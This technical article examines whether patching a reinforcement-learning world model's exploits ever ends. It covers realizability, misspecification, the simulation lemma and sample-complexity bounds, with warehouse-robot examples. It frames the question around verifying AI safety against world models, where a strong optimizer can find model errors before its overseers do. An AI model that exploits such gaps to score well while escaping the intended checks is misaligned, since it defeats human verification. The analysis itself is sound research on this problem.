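# Does patching a world model's exploits ever end? Realizability versus misspecification

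## What are realizability and misspecification, and what would it mean for patching to end?

A world model is a mathematical or learned description of how the state of the world changes in response to actions. Engineers use world models to test behaviour before trying it in reality. A computer searches for the behaviour that scores best in the model, and a robot or control system then carries it out. The search also finds behaviours that score well only because the model is wrong. The usual remedy is to carry out the behaviour in reality, record what happens, refit the model to the old and new data together, and search again. Whether this cycle ever stops seems, at first sight, to depend on whether the true rule for how the world changes is among the models the fitting procedure could return.

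Whether patching ends matters for proposals to verify an AI system's safety against a world model, because a proof that the system behaves well in the model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate about what the system ends up doing. If the system searches harder than the people repairing the model, it may find a remaining error before they do.

### A robot in a warehouse

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. This process has states, actions, a transition rule, a reward and a discount factor. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

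A robot carries boxes across a warehouse. Its state is either upright or fallen, and while upright it can walk or run. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Walking never topples the robot, running topples it with probability 0.01 at each step, and a fallen robot stays down. A running step earns a reward of 1, a walking step earns 0.6, and a step spent fallen earns 0. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the planner, here 100.

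A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the discounted total reward it earns on average. Always walking has a value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Always running has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3, because the robot eventually falls, so the robot should walk.

The engineers do not know the transition rule, so they have to estimate it. According to a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), *World Models*, a world model in reinforcement learning is a learned transition function and a reward predictor, while elsewhere in AI the term now covers many kinds of simulators. Suppose the engineers know the rewards and know that walking is safe, so the only unknown is the chance p that a running step ends in a fall. The model family is the set of all world models that the fitting procedure could return. Here it has one member for every p between 0 and 1, including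 the true dynamics, p = 0.01. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for the policy with the best score in the fitted model. For two states it can be a few lines of arithmetic, and for a real robot it is more likely to be neural network training.

### The patch loop

The engineers have recorded twenty running steps without a fall, which happens about four times in five at the robot's true fall rate. They choose the p that makes the recorded data most likely, which is p = 0. In this model running scores 100 and walking scores 60, so the optimizer returns the policy that always runs. When they try that policy on the real robot, it falls after about a hundred steps, and its real value is about 50 instead of the predicted 100. They add the new data and refit. After a thousand running steps, with the robot stood back up after each fall, they have seen about ten falls. The fitted p is now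 near 0.01 and running scores about 50, so the optimizer returns walking.

The policy that always runs was an exploit, a policy that the world model rates well, or ranks above another, because of an error in the model. A patch consists of trying the exploit in reality, adding the resulting data and refitting the model.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents the same loop as an algorithm that repeatedly collects data with the current policy, fits the model, and optimizes the policy in the model. Control engineers had worked this way for much longer. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes their practice of fitting a model to a first batch of data, testing the resulting controller on the real system, and collecting more data where the model needs it until the controller performs satisfactorily.

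They also explain why one large batch of data at the start is a poor substitute for the loop. Where data are sparse, a fitted model may predict much better outcomes than the real ones, and a policy optimized in the model will then seek out those situations. In a helicopter example, engineers fit a model to an expert's flights near a desired path, and the controller they derive from it strays into regions where the model is inaccurate. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for the single-batch method multiplies the model's error by a mismatch factor, the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. The factor has no upper limit if the policy reaches situations the data never covered.

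In the best-known case, described in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some games. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that in one version of the imitation, policies reached the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but did worse than random play in the real game.

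Researchers call this failure "model exploitation", a phrase with no single origin. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), reinforcement learning took the related terms "model bias" and "compounding error" from control theory, a 1996 paper already used "exploit" in roughly this sense, and the full phrase became common only after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues.

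Many practitioners expect the patching loop to subside by itself. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that real data gathered with the exploiting behaviour usually corrects the model, and that over training the model shows fewer defects while the agent increasingly stays in regions the data cover. Whether this correction happens in a given case depends partly on the model family.

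### Error that shrinks and error that stays

A problem is realizable when the model family contains the true dynamics. Otherwise, the family is misspecified. Ross and Bagnell call the second case agnostic because their method does not assume that the family contains the true dynamics. The warehouse problem was realizable because the true value was p = 0.01 and the family contained every value of p.

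Suppose now that the one in a hundred was an average over wet and dry parts of the floor. Running topples the robot with probability 0.02 on wet tiles and never on dry ones, but the family still has a single p for the whole floor. If half of the running data comes from each surface, the fitted p approaches 0.01, and recording more steps doesn't remove the error of one percentage point on each surface.

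Ross and Bagnell split the error of a fitted model into generalization error and modelling error. Generalization error comes from having too little data, and it typically falls with the square root of the number of observations. For the robot on its original floor, a thousand running steps give an estimate of p with a standard error of about 0.003, and a hundred times as many steps reduce that to about 0.0003. Modelling error is the smallest average error that any model in the family achieves on the data's mix of situations. It is zero in a realizable problem and generally above zero in a misspecified one, where it is an error floor because no amount of data reduces it.

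The floor depends on the data's mix of situations as well as on the family. If an engineer runs the robot only on dry tiles, the fitted model will have p = 0 and predict perfectly, because p = 0 is exactly right for dry tiles. The best-in-family model, the member that fits the data best, also changes with the mix: p is 0 for dry data, 0.01 for an even mix, and 0.02 for wet data.

Misspecification depends on the model family as well as the warehouse. If the engineers give the model one p for dry tiles and another for wet ones, the problem becomes realizable even though the floor is the same. A table with a free probability for every combination of state, action and next state can represent every possible rule over those states, so it is misspecified only if the list of states leaves out something that matters. It is much harder to say which rules a neural network trained on camera images can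 represent.

### Three ways for patching to end

"Patching ends" could mean several things, and a loop can end in one sense while it goes on, or should go on, in another.

The most demanding sense is identification, in which the data rule out every model in the family except the true dynamics p and any models that make the same predictions under every policy. No optimizer can then find an exploit in the model, whatever reward it maximizes.

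A second possibility is that the model remains wrong but no exploit larger than a stated tolerance is left. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this precisely. Two transition rules are exploitable at tolerance ε if there are two policies such that one rule ranks the first above the second by more than ε, and the other ranks the second above the first by more than ε. Here, one rule is the fitted model and the other is the truth. If the fitted p is 0.005, running scores 66.9 in the model against 60 for walking, while in reality walking is better by 9.7. That is an exploit at every tolerance below 6.9. If the fitted p is 0.009, the model is still wrong, but it correctly ranks walking above running. Every fitted p above roughly 0.0067 correctly orders all policies that treat each step alike. So at 0.009 identification has failed, but there is nothing left to exploit among those policies.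 This rarely happens in larger problems. The same paper proves that a rich enough set of policies almost always contains some pair that the two rules rank in opposite orders, which is why the definition needs a tolerance.

Patching could also end in agreement, meaning that the policy in use performs as well in reality as the model predicted. This is the easiest sense for practitioners to check. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a method that plans inside a learned model, reports small differences between predicted and real returns on a simulated task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The paper concludes that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", and suggests that this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Such a test covers only the policy that was running and the situations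 it met.

The model's predictions can match the robot's performance even when the model is badly wrong. Suppose running is nearly safe, with a true p of 0.001, but the robot happened to fall on one of its first two running steps. The fitted p is then 0.5, running scores about 2 in the model, and the optimizer returns walking. The model predicts 60 and the robot earns 60 every time, so comparing prediction with performance will never lead to a patch, although running would be worth 91. By the definition above, this is an exploitable pair with a gap of 31, but optimizing on the fitted model will never reveal it.

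Identification guarantees the other two outcomes, but neither of them guarantees identification or each other. A model may rank all policies correctly and still overstate the value of the one in use. Good performance also does not require identification. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents an algorithm that reaches a near-optimal policy without necessarily building a complete model of its environment, since it can ignore the parts that a good policy does not need. Something close to agreement is enough for the engineer Ross and Bagnell describe, who stops when the controller performs satisfactorily, but it is not enough for a model that has to withstand policies nobody has tried yet.

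### From one-step error to the value of a policy

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved, connects a model's fit to these outcomes. In their version, if every transition probability and average reward in the model is accurate enough, every policy's value in the model lies within ε of its value in reality. The errors can be at most on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return.

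The form now in common use is simpler. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the model have them right, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states in any single step. Then, for every policy,

|value in reality − value in the model| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

An error in the rewards adds that error times the effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ). The main term contains h squared because probability misplaced at one step can lose up to the whole remaining future, which is worth at most h, and there are about h steps at which this can happen.

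Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts too much. Probability that has already gone astray cannot go astray again, yet the standard proof charges for a fresh δ at every step, and over a long horizon the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and the predicted distribution of states instead, which after t steps is still at least (1 − δ)^t. With exact rewards, their bound can be rewritten as

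γδh²/(1 + γδh).

So the error grows with the square of the effective horizon while δ times h is small, then levels off below the maximum value h. For δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, 9 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, and 500 out of 1,000 when γ = 0.999. No smaller bound holds in general. Lobel and Parr show this with a pair of two-state systems that the running robot reproduces. A model with p = 0 and a reality with p = 0.01 differ in value by 49.7, which is exactly what the formula gives.

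This bound has two consequences for patching. First, the policy that scores best in the model falls short of the truly best policy in reality by at most twice the bound, because the model can overestimate the first policy's value and underestimate the second's by up to the bound each. Second, if the bound is no larger than ε, no exploit can exist at tolerance ε, because an inversion of that size requires the model's errors on the two policies to total more than 2ε. As a rule of thumb, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* puts the largest inversion the lemma allows at about 100δ when γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ when γ = 0.99.

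Even in the realizable case, a useful guarantee can take a lot of data. To guarantee the robot's predicted values to within one point out of a hundred, the lemma requires a δ of about one in ten thousand, and the standard error of the fitted p gets that small only after about a million running steps. The lemma covers the worst system that fits its conditions, and this particular robot would need only about sixty thousand steps. On the half-wet floor, the model with a single p has an error of 0.01 however long the robot runs, so the guarantee never improves on 49.7. That figure is an upper limit on the error in the predicted values, and whether an optimizer can exploit the model's error depends on the rewards and the policies available to it.

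The lemma also requires δ to hold for every state and action, but the data come only from states the robot has visited.

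## If the true dynamics are in the family, why do data-driven fixes end the exploits?

An exploit takes the robot to a part of the warehouse where the model is wrong, and the trip produces data that reveal the error. If the model family contains the true dynamics, those data can rule out wrong models but hardly ever the true one. A finite family therefore eventually runs out of wrong models that can lead to exploits.

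### Ruling out models one at a time

Suppose the engineers have a list of 1,000 candidate models. One of them is exactly right, though nobody knows which, and every action has a single fixed outcome. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give a procedure for this setting:

1. For every model still on the list, compute the best plan and its value.
2. Take the model whose best plan has the highest value, and run that plan in reality.
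3. If an observation or reward differs from that model's prediction, cross off every model that got it wrong and return to step 1.

The true model predicts every outcome correctly, so it stays on the list. Each mismatch removes at least the model in use. A list of 1,000 models therefore allows at most 999 mismatches.

This limit doesn't depend on the reward or the optimizer. If the engineers give the robot a new task or a stronger optimizer, the models they have crossed off stay crossed off, so the limit of 999 mismatches applies to all tasks combined. A stronger optimizer may find the mismatches sooner, but it can't find more than 999.

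Once the mismatches stop, the robot earns exactly what the model in use predicts. That prediction was the highest of any model on the list, and the list includes the true model, so the robot earns at least as much as the best plan would in reality. Its plan is therefore the best available from its current state, but the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery if an earlier test wrecked the robot.

Sunehag and Hutter also limit how many steps the robot spends on poor plans. A step can fall short of the best achievable value by more than ε only if a mismatch follows within about log(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, out of a possible 100, this is about 460 steps, so 1,000 models allow at most about 460,000 poor steps. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) extends the result to a finite list of N arbitrary models. Its algorithm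 is near-optimal on all but about N log² N steps, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. If the models have nothing in common, the number of poor steps therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

When patching ends, the model agrees with the results of the plans the robot has run, but it may still be wrong about untried plans. A new reward could lead the robot to run a plan the model gets wrong, causing another mismatch that would count towards the same 999.

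### Why the most optimistic model has to go first

The choice in step 2 matters. Suppose the robot can take three routes to the loading bay, and the list has three models that agree about the main aisle but disagree about the other two routes.

| | Main aisle | Mezzanine | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Model 2 (true) | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The optimistic procedure starts with model 1 and sends the robot over the mezzanine. The robot earns 30 instead of the predicted 90, so the engineers cross off model 1. Model 2 now has the highest value, so the robot crosses the yard and earns 80, as predicted.

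Suppose instead that the engineers pick the model that fits the data best and break ties in favor of model 3. Model 3's best plan is the main aisle, where the robot earns 60 as predicted. All three models predict 60 there, so the data never distinguish them. Because no mismatch ever prompts a patch, the robot uses the main aisle forever and earns 20 less than it could on every trip.

Control theorists studied this problem in the 1970s. In a method they call certainty equivalence, an engineer fits the likeliest model and then acts as if it were true. According to *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026), Mandl showed in 1974 that this method finds the true dynamics if any two models in the family differ in every state and under every action, because then whatever the robot does will tell them apart. But the condition fails even for a choice between a few slot machines,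 since playing one reveals nothing about the others. In 1979 Borkar and Varaiya showed that without this condition, the fitted model ends up correct about the actions its own best policy takes but can stay wrong about everything else.

In this process, fitting by likelihood tends to settle on models that underestimate the reward the robot could get. When a model overestimates a plan, the optimizer tries the plan and the resulting data correct the model. The optimizer doesn't try plans that the model underestimates, so there are no data to correct those errors.

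Kumar and Becker proposed a correction in 1982. At time t, their method picks the model that maximizes

α(t) × (best value in the model) + (average log-likelihood of the data).

The weight α(t) shrinks to zero, so the data eventually outweigh the preference for promising models. But it shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so the preference lasts long enough to get those models tested. Kumar and Becker proved that, in a time-averaged sense, the models then converge to the true dynamics and the policies converge to an optimal one.

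Mete and colleagues observe that current systems also fit first and plan afterwards, including DreamerV3, a widely used program that learns a neural world model and trains its policy inside it. They added a term like Kumar and Becker's to DreamerV3 and tested it on the Atari100K set of video games. Averaged over ten training runs, the mean score rose from 97% to 153%, on a scale where human players are at 100%. The gains were large in some games with rare rewards, such as Private Eye, and in some with frequent rewards, such as Enduro. The result is consistent with the diagnosis, but the convergence proof doesn't cover DreamerV3, because nobody has shown that its neural network can represent the games' true rules.

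### Random outcomes

If a robot falls once in a hundred steps, its falls don't rule out a model with p = 0.005, because that model also allows falls. The first fall rules out only p = 0, which makes falling impossible. To choose among the remaining models, the engineers need to compare likelihoods, the probabilities that the models assign to everything observed so far.

Sunehag and Hutter cross off a model when its likelihood falls below a fraction z of the highest likelihood on the list. This rule can cross off the true model. For any one wrong model, the probability that its likelihood ever exceeds 1/z times the true model's is at most z. The probability of ever crossing off the true model is therefore at most z times the number of wrong models.

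Suppose the engineers list 1,001 values for the robot's chance of falling: 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. With z set to one in 100,000, the risk of ever discarding the true value, 0.01, is at most 1%. Running looks better than walking in every model with p of 0.006 or less, so the optimistic robot keeps running while any of those models remains. Each running step lowers the log-likelihood (natural log) of p = 0.006, relative to the true value, by about 0.0011 on average. That model is discarded when the difference reaches 11.5, after about 10,000 running steps. Walking then looks better in every remaining model, so the robot walks.

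Sunehag and Hutter prove more generally that, with high probability, the true model stays on the list and every wrong model either drops out eventually or makes predictions that converge to the truth along the path the robot takes. The robot's policy then comes arbitrarily close to optimal. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) uses the same kind of test when the robot can't observe the full state, keeping every model whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of the best. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) shows that β must be at least log(KN/η) to keep the true model on a list of N models through K rounds with probability at least 1 − η. For 1,000 rounds, 1,000 models and η = 0.01, the margin is 18.4.

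One round of data can also rule out many models at once. The algorithm in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) picks the remaining model that predicts the highest reward and runs that model's best plan for a batch of trials. If the average reward is within ε/2 of the model's prediction, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the model must be wrong at some time step that the plan reached. The algorithm finds that step, collects more data there by taking random actions, and discards every model that predicts the new data badly.

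The number of rounds in Sun and colleagues' theorem grows with the witness rank rather than the number of models. The witness rank is roughly the number of different situations needed to expose all the wrong models. If a thousand models differ only in how slippery one wet patch is, one visit to the patch can test all of them. The total number of trials does grow with the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring the size of the list at most doubles that part of the total. These results cover only the amount of data needed. Sun and colleagues say that their algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation, because each round requires searching all the remaining models for the most optimistic one.

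### How much error a well-fitting model can hide

In practice, engineers refit after each patch and plan with the most likely model, rather than keeping a list of candidates. If the family contains the true dynamics, there is a limit to how wrong that model can be about the data it was fitted to.

*FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on learning world models with hidden structure, has a clean version with its constants. Let the family contain N models, one of them true. Let the engineers gather n observations, choosing where to look each time in any way that depends on what they have seen so far, and let them fit the likeliest model. Write eᵢ for the share of probability that this model puts on wrong outcomes in the situation of observation i. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

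e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ² ≤ 2 log(N/η),

where each term is an average over the situations that the observation could have come from. For 1,000 models and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 23. It stays at 23 after a million observations, when the typical error must be below 0.005. A thousand times as many models would raise the limit only to 37. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states the same limit, with the same constant, for observations drawn independently. Patching data are not independent, because each policy depends on the earlier data, and that is why the *FLAMBE* version is the one that applies to the loop.

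The proof compares a wrong model q with the truth p. At each observation it computes √(q/p), using their probabilities for what happened. The average of √(q/p) under the truth is 1 − H²/2, where H², the squared Hellinger distance, is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible outcomes. The product of these square roots over all observations, divided by the product of their averages, has an average of 1, so the chance that this ratio exceeds N/η is at most η/N. Over all N models, the chance that it exceeds N/η for any of them is at most η.

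The maximum-likelihood model has a likelihood at least as high as the true model's, because the true model is in the family. Its product of square roots is therefore at least 1, which is possible only if the sum of its H² is at most 2 log(N/η). Since e² is never larger than H², the bound on the errors follows. The proof uses realizability only to compare the two likelihoods.

The limit on H² is much more useful than the limit on e² when the danger is a rare event. In the list of 1,001 fall rates, a model with p = 0.006 is wrong by e = 0.004 at each running step, and the limit on e² would allow 1.4 million such steps. H² is about 0.0005, so the limit on H² allows only 45,000. After that many running steps, with probability at least 99%, the likeliest model has p above 0.006 and the policy that always runs no longer looks best. A thousand steps are usually enough, as in the warehouse example,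 but the theorem also covers unlucky runs.

Most families are infinite, and the engineers' family has a member for every p between 0 and 1. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) replaces N by the number of models needed to approximate every member of the family closely in log-likelihood. Its bound on the average H² has three terms: one that shrinks as the data grow, a small one for the approximation, and one for misspecification, which is zero if the family contains the truth. Some infinite families can't be reduced to a finite list in this way, and for them the guarantee may not exist. Sunehag and Hutter note that even for a countably infinite list of deterministic models, there may be no method that becomes optimal.

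### Priors with a grain of truth

*FLAMBE* gives a limit on the latest model's error over the data already collected. To know how many more surprises to expect, the engineers need a limit on each model's error in predicting the next observation. Bayesian learning gives one. The engineers assign every model a prior weight, adjust the weights according to how well the models predict, and forecast with the weighted average of their predictions.

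Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The weighted average gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so the average's total log loss over all time exceeds the true model's by at most log(1/w). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this to bound the forecasts' errors, showing that with probability at least 1 − η, the sum of H² over all the successive forecasts is at most log(1/w) + 2 log(1/η). For a weight of one in a thousand and η = 0.01, the bound is about 16.

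Because the errors over an endless series of forecasts have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero. This is Bayesian consistency, and it requires only that w be above zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied how players of a repeated game learn to predict each other, described such a prior as having a "grain of truth". With a continuous family no single value has positive weight, but the weight on a small interval around the true value serves nearly as well. Sunehag and Hutter recall a more general theorem, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. If the prior forecast gives positive probability to every set of futures to which the truth gives positive probability, the forecasts of the whole future merge with the true probabilities.

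Consistency makes the forecasts right along the path the robot takes, but that path can still be poor. Sunehag and Hutter remark that a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal on a finite list of deterministic models, even if every model has positive prior weight. In the three-route example, if model 3 has a weight of 0.998 and the others have 0.001 each, the yard has an expected value of about 20, and the agent takes the main aisle forever.

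The same limit tells the engineers how often an exploit can fool them. In each round they plan in the weighted-average model, run the plan in reality and record one transition. As in Ross and Bagnell's method, the run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step and they keep the last transition, so the data reflect the plan's discounted path. The simulation lemma also holds when δ is the average one-step error along that path. If the model misjudges the plan's value by more than ε, the average error there is more than ε/(γh²), where h is the effective horizon. Every such round therefore uses up at least ε²/(γ²h⁴) of the total squared error. The number of such rounds is then at most

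(γ²h⁴/ε²) × (log(1/w) + 2 log(1/η)).

For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and the 16 computed above, this is about 130,000 rounds with one observation each. The formula has no term for the strength of the optimizer or the number of states. It holds however the optimizer picks its plans, because the limit on the forecasts allows for plans that depend on all earlier data.

### How many samples a table of states needs

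A family of 1,000 models is small. Engineers who know nothing about the dynamics may have to fit the full table of transition probabilities. Ross and Bagnell work out the cost of the realizable case for such a table with S states and A actions. Their loop takes half of its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, refits the table, and plans again. The number of samples needed is of order

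C² S² A log(1/η) / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴),

where C is the difference between the highest and the lowest cost of a single step. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, C = 1 and ε = 1, this gives 10,000 × 10 × 10,000 = 10⁹ samples, before constants and logarithms. At one sample per second, collecting them takes about 32 years. With γ = 0.99 the number rises to 10¹³.

Like the limit on surprises, the formula multiplies h⁴/ε² by the complexity of the family. For 1,000 models the complexity term was 16, and for the table it is S²A, or 100,000, which is about the number of free probabilities. Ross and Bagnell attribute the S²A to the size of the family and say that a simpler family can remove any dependence on the number of states. So most of the billion samples are needed because the engineers don't know the dynamics, and knowing some of the physics in advance would greatly reduce the number.

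With these samples, the best policy found in the loop does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose usual situations the exploration distribution covers. If the comparison policy visits some situation five times as often as the exploration data do, the bound on the performance gap grows from order ε to order 5ε. The table can still be inaccurate in places that neither half of the data reaches.

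### The largest exploit left

To rule out every exploit, including those that no current policy uses, the model must be accurate everywhere. Suppose the engineers can collect n samples for every state-action pair. With 100 possible next states and 1,000 state-action pairs, there is a 99% probability that the one-step error δ is at most about 7.4/√n for all pairs at once. By the simulation lemma, no exploit can then be larger than γδh²/(1 + γδh). For γ = 0.9, where values run from 0 to 10, the limits are as follows.

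| Samples per state and action | Samples in total | One-step error, at most | Largest exploit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.074 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 0.0074 | 0.62 |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 0.00074 | 0.07 |

Exploits don't disappear at any point in the table, but the limit on their size keeps shrinking. Once the error is small, the limit falls by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in data. Engineers who can state a tolerance can therefore say when to stop. The limit holds for every reward between 0 and 1, so it still applies when the task changes.

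Engineers can rarely sample every state of a real robot equally often, so the main algorithm in *FLAMBE* searches for gaps in its data. In the simplest version, the next state depends on the current state and action only through one of d hidden categories. In each round, the algorithm fits a model, uses it to plan routes to the categories, and collects data along those routes. Whenever the routes reach a poorly covered category with substantial probability, that category gains enough data to count as known. With H time steps there are at most H × d categories to cover, so the search ends within H × d + 1 rounds. The model then predicts the value of every policy to within ε, for any reward given at a single time step.

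With ten time steps and ten categories, that is 101 rounds. The number of observations proven sufficient is of order H¹¹A⁵d⁵/ε³, which is 10²⁴ for ten actions and an ε of 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof was not designed to make this upper bound tight, and a real system might need far fewer.

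## What can keep patching from ending even when the truth is in the family?

An upper bound like 10²⁴ observations doesn't show that patching is ever that slow, but for some realizable problems it is. In others, patching stops early with the model still wrong, or can't continue without wrecking the robot.

### A simulator with one mistake

Suppose a wall with 1,000 doors now divides the warehouse, and exactly one door is unlocked. A delivery through that door earns 1, and a trip ends when the robot tries a locked door. The robot can instead spend the trip tidying shelves on the near side, which earns 0.3. The engineers' simulator is correct except that every door in it is locked. Their model family has 1,001 members, one with every door locked and one for each door that might be unlocked, so the problem is realizable.

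In the simulator, the best plan is to tidy shelves. The robot does this and earns the predicted 0.3, so nothing prompts a patch. To do better, it would have to try doors, and each locked door rules out only one model. It would need 667 trips for a two-thirds chance of finding the open door, or 6,667 trips if there were 10,000 doors. The simulator doesn't shorten this search because it has no information about which door is open.

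Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning With an Imperfect Model*, proved a general result of this kind for a learner that has a simulator and must find a policy within ε of the best one in tasks of H steps. No algorithm can guarantee this with probability above 2/3 if the number of real trials may grow only polynomially with H, 1/ε and the number of state-action pairs the simulator gets wrong. Even with one wrong pair, the number of trials needed can grow with the number of states. In his example, a wall with a single gate separates the agent from the reward in a grid, and the simulator's wall has no gate.

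Later work finds similar limits. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when the difference between two environments is unknown, data from one can reduce the worst-case amount of data needed from the other by at most a constant factor. The paper calls this bound conservative and then studies easier cases. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) builds its hard cases from a source model that matches reality everywhere except at the best action in certain states.

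Agreement therefore comes on the first trip, although an exploit remains. The simulator ranks tidying 0.3 above a delivery through the unlocked door, but in reality the delivery is better by 0.7. Identification can take 1,000 trips. The elimination argument still guarantees that patching ends, but it could take a very long time. If the wall had one door with a ten-digit keypad, trying all 10 billion codes at one per second would take 317 years.

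### When a few mistakes cost only a few patches

Jiang looked for conditions under which a nearly correct simulator helps. One possible condition is that the best plan in the simulator scores at least as high as the best plan in reality. This excludes the simulator with every door locked, but it allows one in which door 17 is wrongly open and the right door is locked. The robot tries door 17 and fails, and the engineers correct the entry, which leaves every door in the simulator locked. The engineers could have produced the simulator with door 17 open by starting with every door locked and opening one at random.

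Under his stricter condition, the best score in the simulator must stay at least as high as the best score in reality, whichever of the simulator's errors the engineers correct. A simulator with the right door open and three others wrongly open meets this condition, and the robot fails at most three times.

Jiang gives two algorithms. One repairs the model:

1. Find the best plan in the current model and run it for a batch of real trials.
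2. If the average return is within about 0.7ε of the prediction, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep running the plan until some state-action pair has enough observations. Replace that pair's entry in the model with the observed frequencies and return to step 1.

The other algorithm is for simulators that nobody can edit. It ends the simulated trial, with no further reward, whenever a plan reaches a state-action pair where real data have shown the simulator to be wrong.

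With k wrong pairs, repairing takes on the order of k²H⁴/ε³ real trials, and ending trials early takes on the order of k²H²/ε³, regardless of the number of states. For three wrong pairs, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁸ and 10⁶ trials, before constants and logarithms. Trying 1,000 doors one by one takes far fewer trials, so these guarantees matter only when the number of states is enormous.

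The algorithm that ends simulated trials at errors can give up more reward than the one that repairs them. Suppose that in the simulator, the robot jumps straight to the delivery point after passing through the right door. The first algorithm ends every trial at that erroneous jump, which closes off the only useful door. The repairing algorithm would correct the step and keep the door.

If Jiang's condition fails, the repairing algorithm still returns a policy nearly as good as the best plan in the least promising partly corrected simulator. With every door locked, that guarantees the robot only 0.3. Jiang also shows that no algorithm can achieve guarantees of this kind if it gathers all its real data without consulting the simulator, even when his condition holds.

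He calls the assumption that a huge system has only a few wrong pairs a major limitation. He also notes that the usual way to extend such proofs to continuous errors depends on how many small regions are needed to cover the errors, and that this number typically grows exponentially with dimension.

### Families in which each test rules out almost nothing

Without noise, the eluder dimension limits how often a refitted model can match all the data so far and still be clearly wrong on the next test. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced it, and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) studies a slightly smaller version. For a fixed truth and tolerance ε, the definition considers sequences of tests, each paired with a model from the family. Each model's squared errors on all earlier tests must add up to at most ε², and the model must miss the truth by more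 than ε on its own test. The eluder dimension is essentially the length of the longest such sequence.

For a finite family, the eluder dimension is at most the number of models minus one, which gives the 999 mismatches again, but it can be far smaller. A parity function takes d bits and outputs whether the number of ones in a chosen subset is odd or even. There are 2^d such functions, about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits, but Li and colleagues show that their eluder dimension is at most d. Any test that exposes a new error must be linearly independent of the earlier tests, and at most d tests can be linearly independent. For functions that are linear in d numbers, the limit is roughly d times a logarithm.

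A single artificial neuron can be much worse. The common type, the ReLU, outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, then rises linearly with that sum. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this family is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the weights.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a search problem. Suppose the robot picks a movement described by d numbers, scaled so that each movement is a direction x in d dimensions. The reward is

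max(⟨x, θ⟩ − 0.9, 0),

where θ is an unknown direction and ⟨x, θ⟩ is 1 if the two directions coincide. The robot earns nothing unless x points almost exactly along θ. A test that earns zero rules out only the models whose θ lies close to x. If θ is equally likely to be any direction, the geometry of the sphere gives the cost of the search.

| Dimensions | Share of directions that earn anything | Tests for an even chance of finding one, at least |
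|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 12,500 | 6,250 |
| 20 | 1 in 72 million | 36 million |
| 50 | 1 in 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |

Dong and colleagues state that the number of tests grows like (1/ε)^(d−2), where ε is the largest reward. That exponent looks too high, because they use ε as the distance the rewarding directions extend from θ, and the actual distance is about √(2ε). Li and colleagues use √(2ε) and get an exponent of d/2. The number of tests grows exponentially with d in either case.

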